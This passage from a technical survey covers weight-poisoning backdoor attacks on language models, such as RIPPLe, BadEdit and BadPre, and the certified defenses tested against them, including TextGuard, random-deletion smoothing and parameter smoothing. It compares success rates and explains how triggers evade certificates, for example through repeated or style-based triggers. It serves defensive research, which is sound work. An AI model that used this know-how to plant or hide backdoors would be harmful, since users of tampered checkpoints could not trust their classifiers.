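| RIPPLe | BERT | All weights, learning rate 0.0001 | – | 18.0% |
| Poisoned early layers | BERT | All weights, learning rate 0.0001 | – | 56.5% |
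| BadEdit | GPT2-XL | All weights | 100% | 100% |
| BadEdit | GPT-J | All weights | 100% | 89.34% |
| Training with a rare word as trigger | BERT | All weights | – | 77.63% |
| Training with a rare word as trigger | BERT | LoRA | – | 99.70% |
| Training with a fixed sentence as trigger | LLaMA | All weights | – | 14.19% |
| Training with a fixed sentence as trigger | LLaMA | LoRA | – | Close to 100% |

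The victim's training settings affect whether a backdoor survives. Kurita and colleagues suggested a high learning rate, close to the point where training breaks down, as a countermeasure. A year later, Li, Song and colleagues showed that a backdoor in the early layers often survives it. However, their attack reduced clean accuracy to 89.5%, three points below that of an untampered model, and an owner with a clean copy for comparison might notice the drop.

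An attack's success also depends on the task. Spam is hard to disguise, probably because its signs are so obvious. On emails from the energy company Enron, RIPPLe alone had a flip rate of 0.4%, and also changing the embeddings raised it to 57.8%. A trigger also has less effect in a long text. On IMDb reviews, which average 230 words, the early-layer attack flipped 15.0% of labels with one trigger and 55.7% with ten.

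The last four rows come from *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024). LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. This leaves the attacker's changes in place, and the backdoor usually survives. Few people have the compute to retrain every weight of a large model, so they are likely to use a method like LoRA.

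BadEdit survived clean fine-tuning better than the attacks that Li, Li and colleagues compared it with. When they used conventional training on the same 15 samples to plant a backdoor in GPT-J, the attack's success rate was 95.02%, but it fell to zero after clean fine-tuning. However, 15 samples are very few for conventional training, so the comparison favors BadEdit.

Most of these figures are now of historical interest, because the models are old and small. The most recent come from He and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments include LLaMA3-8B. With TextGuard defending against RIPPLe, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 52.62% for the smaller version of BERT and 29.95% for LLaMA3-8B. He and colleagues suggest that larger models may be inherently more robust. But the experiment doesn't isolate size, because they fine-tuned all of BERT's weights and used LoRA for LLaMA3-8B, training the equivalent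 of 0.44% of its parameters. If Zhao and colleagues are right, LoRA should have helped the backdoor survive, so something else must explain the lower rate. It could be size, or RIPPLe could have been a poor fit for a model so unlike BERT. BadEdit's results on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, give little reason to rely on size as a defense.

Fine-tuning a suspect checkpoint may remove the backdoor, but the defender can't test whether it did, because the success rate depends on a trigger the defender doesn't know.

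### What weight access does to each premise

The proofs against data poisoning assume that the attacker acts through training samples, but an attacker who edits the weights need not poison any. Suppose a defender runs DPA with 200 shards of clean comments and fine-tunes every classifier from the same backdoored BERT. If all 200 classifiers label a comment containing "cf" as "acceptable", the defender gets DPA's strongest possible certificate, which covers up to 99 altered samples. The certificate is valid, since altering 99 of the fine-tuning samples could not change this answer, but it does not cover the backdoor in BERT's weights. Bagging has the same problem. With no poisoned samples, its formula gives a 100% chance of a clean bag, but every classifier trained on those bags is still backdoored.

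Screening the data fails for the same reason. Li, Li and colleagues point out that methods for finding poisoned samples do not apply to BadEdit, because the victim never receives any.

The proofs also need a limit on the attack, such as a number of samples or trigger words. A useful equivalent for weights is hard to find. Counting the changed weights doesn't work, because a tiny edit can have a large effect. BERT's smaller version has about 110 million parameters, with 768 in each word's embedding, so replacing the embeddings of five trigger words changes about 0.0035% of the parameters. When Kurita and colleagues tested this edit without RIPPLe, in a fine-tuning setting that tends to weaken backdoors, the flip rate was 38.6%, against 6.3% for an untampered model. In DPA, one bad sample can affect only one shard, but nothing in an ordinary neural network confines the effect of a changed weight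 in this way.

Some certificates assume a limit on the total distance between the tampered and original weights, which is a more promising approach. But the defender can't measure that distance without the original weights, and the attacker can change the weights by more than the limit.

Voting defenses add a third premise, that the attack reaches only some of the classifiers. Shards, bags and TextGuard's word groups all limit how many classifiers poisoned training data can affect, but every classifier starts from the same checkpoint. If an attacker has tampered with that checkpoint, all the classifiers can share the same fault. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that a variant of DPA was the best of several defenses against poisoned text data, but it tested no attacks on pretrained weights and notes that the results there might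 differ.

The last premise is that the reference classifier starts from clean weights. Let T(θ, D) be the classifier the defender's procedure produces from starting weights θ and samples D. The defender wants agreement with T(θ, D), but once an attacker replaces θ with θ′, the proofs guarantee only agreement with T(θ′, D).

To check that θ is genuine, the defender can use the checksum that publishers often provide, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. A matching checksum rules out tampering by a mirror site, but as Kurita and colleagues note, the defender still has to trust whoever first published the weights.

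### TextGuard on a tampered checkpoint

TextGuard keeps only one of its two guarantees when an attacker has tampered with the checkpoint. The argument that follows is based entirely on how Pei and colleagues built the method, though they do not make this argument themselves.

Suppose the defender fine-tunes all m group classifiers from a tampered checkpoint and then leaves them unchanged. Let h_j be the finished classifier for group j, and let S_j(x) be the sorted words of text x that the hash function assigns to that group. Each h_j sees S_j(x) and nothing else. If someone inserts k different words into x, anywhere and as often as they like, at most k of these fragments change. Every other classifier receives exactly the same input as before and returns the same vote. The label is therefore safe under TextGuard's usual condition, where M_y and M_c are again the vote counts and t_c settles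 ties:

M_y − max over c ≠ y of (M_c + t_c) ≥ 2k

Here the condition compares the deployed classifier's outputs on two versions of a text, so it is a stability guarantee. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds whether the classifiers are well trained, backdoored or random.

Suppose a filter with nine groups is given an abusive comment containing "cf", and the backdoor works perfectly in the group that receives this word. That group votes "acceptable". If one other group makes an ordinary error, the comment is still labeled "abusive" by seven votes to two, and any two further trigger words can't change that. With DPA, every classifier reads the whole comment, so the same backdoor could turn every vote to "acceptable".

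The guarantee also covers deletions, because removing a word changes only that word's group. TextGuard's original proof excludes deletions, since an attacker could delete different words from different training samples and so affect every group. That can't happen here, because the classifiers are already trained and only one text changes. The defender needs the guarantee to cover deletions because a submitted comment may already contain the trigger. A certificate for two words means that removing any two words would leave the label the same, so a trigger of one or two inserted words can't have caused that label. Replacing a word may count as two changes, since the old and new words can belong to different groups.

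Splitting the text also interferes with two-word triggers. If a backdoor responds only to "cf" and "bb" together, a nine-group filter puts the two words in different groups eight times out of nine, so no classifier receives both. An attacker who knows the hash function could choose words that share a group, but would then control only one vote.

The guarantee holds only if the defender runs their own code for splitting and voting, and if each classifier always gives the same answer for the same fragment. Any shortening of long texts must also come after the split. Otherwise, an inserted word could push other words off the end of the text and alter several groups at once.

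An attacker can also edit the weights so that the votes are close and few texts receive a certificate. This makes the filter less useful, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

To prove clean agreement, the defender has to count the groups whose votes the attacker may have changed and show that the winner's lead is at least twice that number. All m groups start from the tampered checkpoint, so the required lead is 2m. The largest possible lead is m, so the condition fails for every text, even when the vote is unanimous. In the earlier example of a filter that accepts abuse of one religious group, comments full of words about that religious group might receive nine votes for "acceptable" and therefore a stability certificate for four words.

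### TextGuard's measured results under weight attacks

He and colleagues ran TextGuard on tampered BERT checkpoints. These are their results for SST-2:

| Attack | Attacker's data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe | The victim's dataset | 74.95% | 65.24% | 52.62% |
| Poisoned early layers | A similar dataset | 76.12% | 71.45% | 47.83% |
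| BadPre | None from the task | 85.60% | 84.12% | 33.56% |

A 52.62% success rate is consistent with the stability argument, because the guarantee protects only texts where the winner has a large enough lead. He and colleagues used 20 classifiers, to match the number in their own method, whereas Pei and colleagues got their best certified results with three. SST-2 sentences average about ten words, so with 20 groups, around 12 of the classifiers receive no words and the others receive very few. One inserted word can change the result only where the winner leads by two votes or fewer, but such narrow leads are probably common here.

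We can't tell how much of the 52.62% the trigger caused, because the rate at which the classifier mistakenly produces the target label without a trigger is missing. With a clean accuracy of 74.95%, the classifier already makes many mistakes, and some of them happen to produce that label.

The other columns don't settle the question. In a two-class task, any sentence from outside the target class gets either its correct label or the target label. Accuracy and attack success on a single set of such sentences would therefore add up to 100%, but for RIPPLe they add up to 117.86%. The accuracy figure probably includes sentences from both classes. If the classes are equal in size and the trigger never pushes a sentence away from the target label, the fall in accuracy from 74.95% to 65.24% means that the trigger raised the flip rate by at least 19 points. Up to 33 of the 52.62 points would then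 be ordinary errors. This reading fits the BadPre row poorly, so the estimate for RIPPLe is rough. With a third of the non-target sentences mislabeled, BadPre's accuracy over both classes could not exceed 83.22%, but the table has 84.12%.

He and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 72.34% for TextGuard on SST-2 when an attacker may change 10% of the words, or about one word per sentence. Certified accuracy should be a lower bound on accuracy under attack, yet this figure is higher than the 65.24% they measured under RIPPLe. Sentences of fewer than ten words may account for part of the gap, since one inserted word exceeds 10% of their length. The 72.34% is also far above the 39.04% that Pei and colleagues certified against one trigger word at their best setting. It is safer not to treat the 72.34% as a guarantee for the classifier built from the RIPPLe checkpoint.

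The clean-accuracy column is more informative about clean agreement, which failed in practice as well as in theory. The three rows used the same defense, task and fine-tuning data and differed only in the checkpoint. Two of the ensembles had accuracies of 74.95% and 85.60%, so they disagreed on at least 10.65% of ordinary sentences, which contained no trigger. At least one of them must then have disagreed with an ensemble built from untampered BERT on more than 5% of these sentences. Each figure is an average over five runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

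The gap may be unusually large. All eight other defenses in the comparison also had lower clean accuracy under RIPPLe than under BadPre, which suggests that this RIPPLe checkpoint was damaged. The original attack by Kurita and colleagues left clean accuracy intact.

### When data poisoning and model poisoning coincide

The same attack can be data poisoning for one party and model poisoning for another. Suppose an outsider plants documents on websites, and an honest supplier collects them to train a language model. This is data poisoning for the supplier but model poisoning for a news site that downloads the trained checkpoint. He et al. assume this situation, with an attacker who adds triggered samples to the pretraining data and a defender who has only the resulting checkpoint and some clean texts for fine-tuning.

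An honest supplier could in principle use a certified training method. But DPA and bagging certify the vote of many separately trained models, and suppliers normally publish a single checkpoint. The certificate would not cover a classifier that someone else fine-tunes from that checkpoint.

If the supplier poisons its own pretraining data, the two categories coincide. The supplier also controls the code, the seed and the number of bad samples, so a defense can't credibly assume a limit on that number. The supplier could also have edited the weights directly. A guarantee that holds for all possible weights therefore covers poisoned pretraining data as well. A guarantee against poisoned data does not cover every weight edit, because a checkpoint altered with BadEdit may not correspond to any training run on any dataset.

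## Random deletion at test time, a guarantee that holds for any weights

TextGuard's stability guarantee holds on a tampered checkpoint, but the defender has to fine-tune a separate classifier for every word group. Random deletion, a form of randomized smoothing that uses deletion as the noise, needs only one classifier. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with most of its words deleted at random, and a vote over these labels decides the final one. If a copy no longer contains the trigger, the trigger cannot affect that copy's label, whatever the attacker did to the weights.

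### How deletion limits a trigger

Suppose the comment filter deletes each word independently with probability p = 0.9. The word "cf" then survives in one copy out of ten, so even a perfect backdoor can change only a tenth of the votes.

The general argument is short. Let x be a clean text and x′ the same text after an attacker has inserted r words anywhere in it. All r words vanish from a copy of x′ with probability p^r. Because the deletions are independent, what remains in those copies has exactly the same distribution as what remains of x. If a label gets a share q of the votes on x, it therefore gets the same share q among the trigger-free copies of x′. In the worst case it gets no votes from the other copies, so its share on x′ is at least

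p^r · q

The label still wins if this is more than one half. With p = 0.9 and a vote share of 95% on the clean text, the share after six inserted words is at least 0.531 × 0.95 = 0.505, so the label still wins. With seven, the lower bound falls to 0.478 × 0.95 = 0.454, so the radius is six.

This proof doesn't use the model's weights. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because an attacker can build the worst case. A backdoor that activates whenever at least one trigger word survives, and doesn't change the votes of other copies, lowers the share to exactly p^r · q. Backdoors that need two words together are much less effective, since "cf" and "bb" both survive in only 1% of copies.

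Even with a unanimous vote, the radius r cannot exceed the point where p^r falls to one half, where p is the deletion rate. The maximum radius is 3 words at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, so a larger radius requires heavier deletion.

As with TextGuard, the defender's own code must process the text before any shortening. The attacker may know the deletion rate but must not be able to predict the random numbers, or they could place the trigger where it won't be deleted.

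### Texts that may already contain a trigger

The formula above starts from the vote on a clean text, which suits a test set. But a moderator has only the submitted comment, which may already contain the trigger, and wants to know whether the label would have been different without the trigger.

Let q′ be the winning label's vote share on the received text, and suppose that up to r of its words are the attacker's. The copies that have lost all r of those words make up a share p^r of the total. Across all copies, a share 1 − q′ voted against the label. Even if every one of those votes came from trigger-free copies, the label keeps its majority among them as long as 1 − q′ is less than half of p^r, or

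q′ > 1 − 0.5 · p^r

The trigger-free copies are distributed like copies of the original text, so the original text gets the same label. The defender doesn't need to know which words are suspect.

With p = 0.9 and a vote share of 95%, this condition covers 21 inserted words, compared with six when the defender measured the same 95% on a clean text. The radii differ because the vote on a received text already includes any effect of the trigger. On a clean text the attacker has yet to act, so the proof must assume that every copy in which a trigger word survives could be misclassified. With seven trigger words, that is 52% of the copies. On a received text, the classifier gave only 5% of all copies a different label. With 21 trigger words, about 11% of the copies are trigger-free, so at most 46% of those trigger-free copies can have received a different label.

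This radius has no fixed maximum, but the number of samples limits it. If 4,000 copies all agree and the defender accepts an error probability of 5%, the lower bound on the vote share is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 61 words at p = 0.9.

### From synonyms to arbitrary edits

The first smoothing certificates for text covered only substitutions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced words at random with synonyms and certified that no choice of listed synonyms could change the vote. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes the method as applicable to any model, an advantage over earlier proofs that depended on a network's structure. But like CROWD, it doesn't cover inserted words. A later method, RanMASK, replaces random words with a mask symbol. Its certificate covers substitutions with any word, but a single insertion still voids it.

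Deletion handles all three kinds of edit, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, proved. Their results include both insertion formulas above. For replacements, consider the copies that have lost all r of the affected words. They make up a share p^r and look the same before and after the attack. All the other copies may switch, so the label keeps at least

q − (1 − p^r)

The same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With p = 0.9 and a 95% vote, it covers five edits. The proof for mixtures uses the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

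Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the "words" are the bytes of a program file. On one collection, an undefended detector was 98.9% accurate. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced accuracy to 96.5% and gave a median radius of 137 bytes, just below the maximum of 138 for that deletion rate. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. The detector can still classify program files after so much deletion because the files are so long.

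RS-Del also lets the defender require more than a simple majority for one label. Suppose the comment filter accepts a comment only if "acceptable" gets at least 80% of the votes. To get an abusive comment through, an attacker has to lower the "abusive" share from 95% to 20%, and the radius for such comments grows from six inserted words to 14. In the malware tests, adjusting this threshold raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. But with the stricter threshold, more harmless comments fall short of 80% and go to a moderator.

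*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same group, extended the method to text and to tasks with more than two labels. The group fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on texts with words deleted, because conventionally trained classifiers generally do poorly on fragments. The certificate is valid without this training, which affects only how often the classifier is right and how clear the votes are.

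| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius, any edits | Inserted words covered, received text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 5 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 4 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 26 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 26 |
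| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 21 |

The last column is calculated from the median radii and is not a published result. A radius of two for arbitrary edits requires the winning label to have at least a certain lead, and the same lead is enough to guarantee the label against more insertions in a received text. At least half of the texts in each collection reach the figure in the last column. The published radii therefore considerably understate the protection for a defender who worries only about inserted triggers.

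Each of these certificates has an error probability of 5% and uses 4,000 copies of the text. In later measurements by the same group, certifying one IMDb review took 3.3 seconds on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. A million reviews would take about 38 days on one A100.

### Why short texts suffer

At a deletion rate of 90%, an average AG's News item keeps about four words, and Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.72% and a median radius of three. At 95%, only about two words remain. Accuracy fell to 87.75%, and the median radius did not increase. On SpamAssassin, where emails are six times as long, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased the median radius from six to ten and left accuracy unchanged at 97.81%.

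IMDb reviews are about as long as the emails but have a much smaller radius and lose five points of accuracy, so length isn't the only factor. Sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which deletion usually removes, while signs of spam tend to appear throughout a message.

Very short texts are a harder problem. At a deletion rate of 90%, a six-word comment loses all its words in 53% of copies, and the classifier gives every empty copy the same label. The filter must therefore give all comments of up to six words the same label, whether or not they contain threats. This follows from the guarantee. The vote on an empty text is always unanimous, so its label is guaranteed not to change when up to six words are inserted, and any comment of up to six words is an empty text with those words inserted.

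Slightly longer texts are affected too. A ten-word sentence, about the average in SST-2, is deleted entirely in 35% of copies. Any label other than the one for the empty text can get at most 65% of the votes, which limits the clean-text radius to two insertions. A site with mostly short comments has to use a lower deletion rate and accept a smaller radius.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, vary the deletion rate with the length of the text. For a text of n words, the rate is

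max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words that this rate would leave in a text of average length. With a minimum of 90% on IMDb, k is 23. A review of 460 words then loses 95% of its words and keeps about 23, where a fixed rate of 90% would keep 46.

The simple proof no longer works because inserting words also raises the deletion rate, so trigger-free copies tend to be shorter than copies of the clean text. The AdaptDel proof sorts the copies by how many words they keep and assumes that the label's votes come from the lengths where the change in rate does the most damage. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements at one radius after another until it finds a combination that might change the label.

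AdaptDel+ is a variant that searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of text lengths. The table shows the mean radius for arbitrary edits, with accuracy in brackets. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

| Collection | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (star ratings) | 0.75 (58.57%) | 0.99 (56.98%) | 0.77 (56.22%) |
| IMDb | 2.35 (88.26%) | 2.86 (87.99%) | 2.77 (88.06%) |
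| SpamAssassin | 5.03 (97.81%) | 6.25 (97.73%) | 12.35 (96.93%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.20%) | 5.65 (97.88%) | 10.69 (95.09%) |

AdaptDel's gains are modest. The large improvement from AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin probably comes mostly from heavier deletion, since CERT-ED already had a median radius of ten there with a fixed deletion rate of 95%. Yelp is the worst case, where accuracy is 69.25% before smoothing and falls by more than ten points under every method. Texts of below-average length gain nothing from AdaptDel because they stay at the minimum deletion rate.

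A low minimum deletion rate reduces accuracy only slightly, but the guarantee covers a smaller radius. With a minimum of 60%, AdaptDel's accuracy on IMDb was 93.15%, compared with 93.48% for the undefended model, and the mean radius was 0.86. With a minimum of 95%, accuracy fell to 85.25% and the mean radius rose to 4.26.

### Noise as a way to neutralize a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. They therefore looked for defenses that work without detection. In one, which they call evaluation-time immunization, the user smooths the possibly backdoored classifier with random noise on each input, much as Cohen and colleagues do.

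The method requires a known limit on how far a triggered input can be from the original, and the noise must extend slightly beyond that limit. In one example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who can get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. Noise larger than those changes would scramble the trigger.

Immunization is meant to give the user a useful answer, not just a stable one. Noise alone is not enough for this, because combining the answers on nearby inputs gives the right result only if the classifier is right on most of them and the true answer rarely changes between them. The second condition is plausible for a loan, because an application for $10,001 should get the same decision as one for $10,000. It is less plausible for a film review, where deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. A deletion certificate needs neither condition,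 because it guarantees only stability.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the size or type of the noise can prepare for it, for example by using a trigger that makes a larger change to the input. In the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralize the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on clean inputs. They conclude that the method "does not provide absolute immunity".

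The warning applies to deletion as well. An attacker who knows the deletion rate still cannot make a certificate false, and RS-Del's threat model explicitly allows the attacker to know it. But an attacker who knows that the filter deletes 90% of words will choose a trigger of seven words or more. The defender could raise the rate to 99%, which would raise the ceiling to 68 words but leave only about two words of an average IMDb review.

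### Attacks outside the guarantee

An attacker can make a trigger longer by repeating one word. If "cf" appears ten times, at least one instance survives in 65% of copies at a deletion rate of 90%, which is enough for a perfect backdoor to win the vote. TextGuard handles repetition better because the ten instances still affect only one vote. Deletion works better against longer phrases in long texts. With a 95% clean vote, it can guarantee the prediction against the five-word trigger sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which TextGuard cannot do with nine groups.

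A large radius on a received text is also no evidence that the text is clean. Suppose an attacker adds "cf" forty times to an abusive comment that would otherwise get a unanimous "abusive" vote. With a perfect backdoor, "acceptable" gets 98.5% of the votes, and the received-text formula gives a radius of 33 words. This certificate is correct, because at least seven instances of "cf" remain after the removal of any 33 words, and seven are enough to win the vote. The defender therefore has to decide how long a trigger could plausibly be before using the radius to judge whether a text is clean.

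Triggers that are topics or styles are harder to defend against, because there may be no clean version of the text within any useful radius. In the earlier example of a filter that accepts abuse of one religious group, the trigger is the subject of the whole comment, and deletion will often fail to hide it. The AG's News classifier still identified the topic of 91.72% of items from about four remaining words, and the same words could activate a backdoor. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who paraphrases the whole text in a particular style, because that takes far more edits than the radius allows.

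As with TextGuard, the attacker can also edit the weights so that the votes are close or wrong. The classifier may still work well on full texts, so the defender should measure the accuracy of the smoothed vote. This test would reveal a general loss of accuracy, but could easily miss errors confined to one rare subject. Deletion doesn't limit how far a weight edit can move the vote on an unaltered text, which is why some researchers also add noise to the weights.

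The published tests don't measure how these certificates perform on poisoned checkpoints. The experiments in RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel all start from untampered models and attack only the input. Tests on poisoned BERT checkpoints by He and colleagues included their own smoothing method, but it uses a different kind of noise. Researchers still need to measure how many texts would receive a certificate, and whether fine-tuning on fragments weakens a backdoor or helps it respond to a single surviving word.

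## Certificates based on adding noise to the weights

Random deletion limits what an inserted trigger can do, but an attacker who edits the weights can still change the vote on ordinary texts. Parameter smoothing adds noise to the weights instead of the text. It can in principle provide clean agreement on a tampered checkpoint, which neither random deletion nor TextGuard can do, but only if the attacker's edit is smaller than a certified distance.

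### From votes to a distance between weights

The defender makes many copies of a finished classifier, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the weights of each copy, and lets the copies vote on a text. The calculation is the one Cohen and colleagues used for images, with weights in place of pixels. Suppose a label wins a share q of the votes, and the weights then shift by a total distance ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The label still wins as long as

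‖δ‖ < s · Φ⁻¹(q)

With s = 0.01 and a vote share of 99%, the certified distance is 0.023.

A defender with tampered weights θ′ can run this vote without knowing the original weights θ. If θ lies within the certified distance of θ′, a vote among noisy copies of θ would give this text the same label. This guarantees clean agreement with a smoothed version of the untampered classifier, whether or not the text contains a trigger. The guarantee would also cover the filter that accepts abuse of one religious group, since the untampered filter would have rejected those comments. To rely on it, however, the defender has to know that θ is within the certified distance.

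### CRFL and the role of clipping

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed parameter smoothing for federated learning. In each round, the server averages the clients' updates and clips the resulting model, shrinking the whole weight vector if its length exceeds a limit ρ. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and sends the model back to the clients. After the last round, the server clips the model again and makes 1,000 noisy copies, which vote on every input. This takes much less computation than RAB, which trains every voting model separately.

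In the attack that CRFL covers, malicious clients train on samples with a trigger during one round and multiply their updates by a scale factor, so that these outweigh the honest ones. The proof compares the final model with the one that clean data would have produced. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy versions of the two models, which measures how easily a statistician could tell them apart. For one malicious client, the divergence is at most

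2 · (w γ n η b L a)² / σ² · C

Here w is the client's share in the average, γ the scale factor, n the number of local training steps, η the learning rate, b the poisoned share of each batch and a the size of the trigger. L limits how much a change to a sample can change the training update, and C accounts for the clean rounds after the attack. The label is guaranteed if the divergence does not exceed

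−ln(1 − (√P_a − √P_b)²)

where P_a is a lower bound on the winning label's vote share and P_b an upper bound on the runner-up's.

The theorem therefore covers only what a client can do through training samples and a known scale factor, not arbitrary edits to the weights. With the settings that Xie and colleagues used for MNIST, a unanimous vote certifies triggers up to a size of about 2.0 when the attacker multiplies the update by 10. If the attacker multiplies it by 1,000, this limit falls to 0.02.

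Clipping makes the bound possible in two ways. It keeps L finite, because L grows with the size of the weights. It also keeps the clean and poisoned models within 2ρ of each other, so adding noise always makes their distributions overlap to some extent. Each clean round then multiplies the bound by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, which is less than one, and C is the product of these factors.

In the experiments, though, the clean rounds contributed almost nothing to the certificate. On MNIST, ρ was at least 2 and σ was 0.01, so each factor was practically 1. Reducing C to about 0.01 in 100 rounds would require noise with a standard deviation of ρ/2. For a model with 7,840 weights, the norm of that noise would be about 44 times the norm of the weights.

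The clipping argument holds for any starting weights, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint could try it too. With enough clipping and noise in every layer, the finished classifier would hardly depend on the checkpoint. This would remove the backdoor, but it would also erase what BERT learned in pretraining.

CRFL's proof also requires a convex loss, meaning one with no solutions that are only locally best, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler type of model, on digits, letters and loan records. The largest model had about 37,000 weights. Xie and colleagues' value for L covers the altered pixels or loan data but not the attackers' false labels.

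Later work has not extended the approach to checkpoints from an untrusted supplier. Rose and Oprea (2026) and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) still derive their certificates by smoothing a training procedure that the defender runs.

### Bounds without random noise

Some researchers calculate the worst effect of a weight change directly. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much the winning label's lead can shrink if no weight in a layer moves by more than a small amount ε. The bound multiplies together the norms of the later layers, because each layer can magnify an error. If ten later layers could each double an error, the bound would have to allow for a factor of 1,024, even if the real effect were small. The bound is therefore likely to be loosest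 for changes near the input, where some attacks on BERT plant the backdoor.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction. One of its results uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the weights. If the winning label leads by a margin m and each unit of weight distance can reduce that margin by at most K, no weight change smaller than m/K can change the label.

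Bit flips are a more clearly limited kind of weight change. An attacker can flip bits in the memory rows that hold a model's weights by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. In a model that stores each weight in eight bits, a single flip can turn 85 into −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether any such flip could break a stated property, such as the label staying the same for all inputs in a given region. The tool first calculates the range of outputs that the possible flips could produce. If this range is too wide to settle the question, the tool translates the question into an exact optimization problem and passes it to a solver. The method is sound and complete, so with enough computing time it either proves that no successful flip exists or finds one.

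The method proved most of the untampered networks in the tests safe. These networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and were trained to recognize digits or avoid aircraft collisions. By default, the attacker could flip up to four bits in one parameter. This limit is realistic for an attack on memory, because flipping many chosen bits is slow and unreliable. But a supplier can rewrite all 110 million weights of BERT before anyone downloads it, and Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who can change the memory directly.

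### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

The closest published attempt at a weight-noise certificate for text is Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (FRS), which He and colleagues presented in 2025. They aim for both guarantees together. If θ′ and θ are the classifier's weights after fine-tuning from the tampered and the clean checkpoint, the goal is

f(x′; θ′) = f(x; θ)

for every text x′ within a stated number of edits of the clean text x. The method has five steps.

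1. During fine-tuning on clean texts, the defender clips the weights after every step and adds Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output.
2. After fine-tuning, the defender makes 20 copies of the classifier and adds fresh noise to the same ten layers of each. The same 20 copies then serve for every text.
3. For each new text, a tree search looks for the part that may contain a trigger. It divides the text into segments, tries out small edits and measures how far the classifier's label probabilities move. The segments with the greatest effect count as suspicious.
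4. The defender makes randomized versions of the text by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words, and does so with a higher probability in the suspicious segments.
5. The 20 copies label the randomized versions, and the majority decides.

The term "fuzzing" comes from software testing, where it means running a program on many altered inputs to find bugs. Concentrating the noise should leave more of the genuine text intact. The search is also fast, at about 200 texts per second.

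These are the results on SST-2:

| Model and attack | Clean accuracy, FRS | Accuracy with trigger, FRS | Attack success rate, FRS | Attack success rate, TextGuard | Attack success rate, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RIPPLe | 82.36% | 73.25% | 45.12% | 52.62% | 92.3% |
| BERT, poisoned early layers | 85.67% | 82.91% | 34.25% | 47.83% | 89.4% |
| BERT, BadPre | 91.64% | 91.02% | 18.64% | 33.56% | 87.2% |
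| LLaMA3-8B, RIPPLe | 89.83% | 84.76% | 26.82% | 29.95% | – |

FRS did better than TextGuard in every row, but an attack success rate of 45.12% is far too high for a filter that people rely on. As with TextGuard, some of the counted successes are probably ordinary errors, since accuracy with the trigger and attack success add up to more than 100%. On LLaMA3-8B, RIPPLe's attack success rate was 24.28% on the offensive-post detection task and 23.73% on AG's News. Against BadPre on this model, He and colleagues report an improvement of at most 10% over no defense.

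The weight noise accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When He and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the method, the RIPPLe attack's success rate on BERT rose from 45.12% to 51.09%, still far below the 92.3% without any defense. Raising the noise from 0.005 to 0.04 lets parameter smoothing certify a distance eight times as large for the same votes, but the BadPre attack's success rate rose slightly, from 18.48% to 20.15%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.79% to 89.98%.

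It is also unclear how much noise the experiments used during fine-tuning. Three passes through the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, in batches of 32, take about 650 steps. Independent noise of 0.01 at each step would add up to about 0.25 per weight, while training at the stated learning rate of 0.00002 would move a weight by roughly 0.013 at most. Clipping shrinks all weights in proportion, so it would not remove the noise. A classifier treated this way would be unlikely to reach 91.64% accuracy, which suggests the actual noise was smaller or the procedure differed from the published formula.

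He and colleagues list as a success an example in which they treat "not" as a trigger in "The movie is not worth watching" and FRS restores the label "positive". That label is wrong if the reviewer meant the sentence as written. The versions with and without "not" are one edit apart, so any classifier that is stable at that radius must mislabel one of them.

### Gaps in the proof

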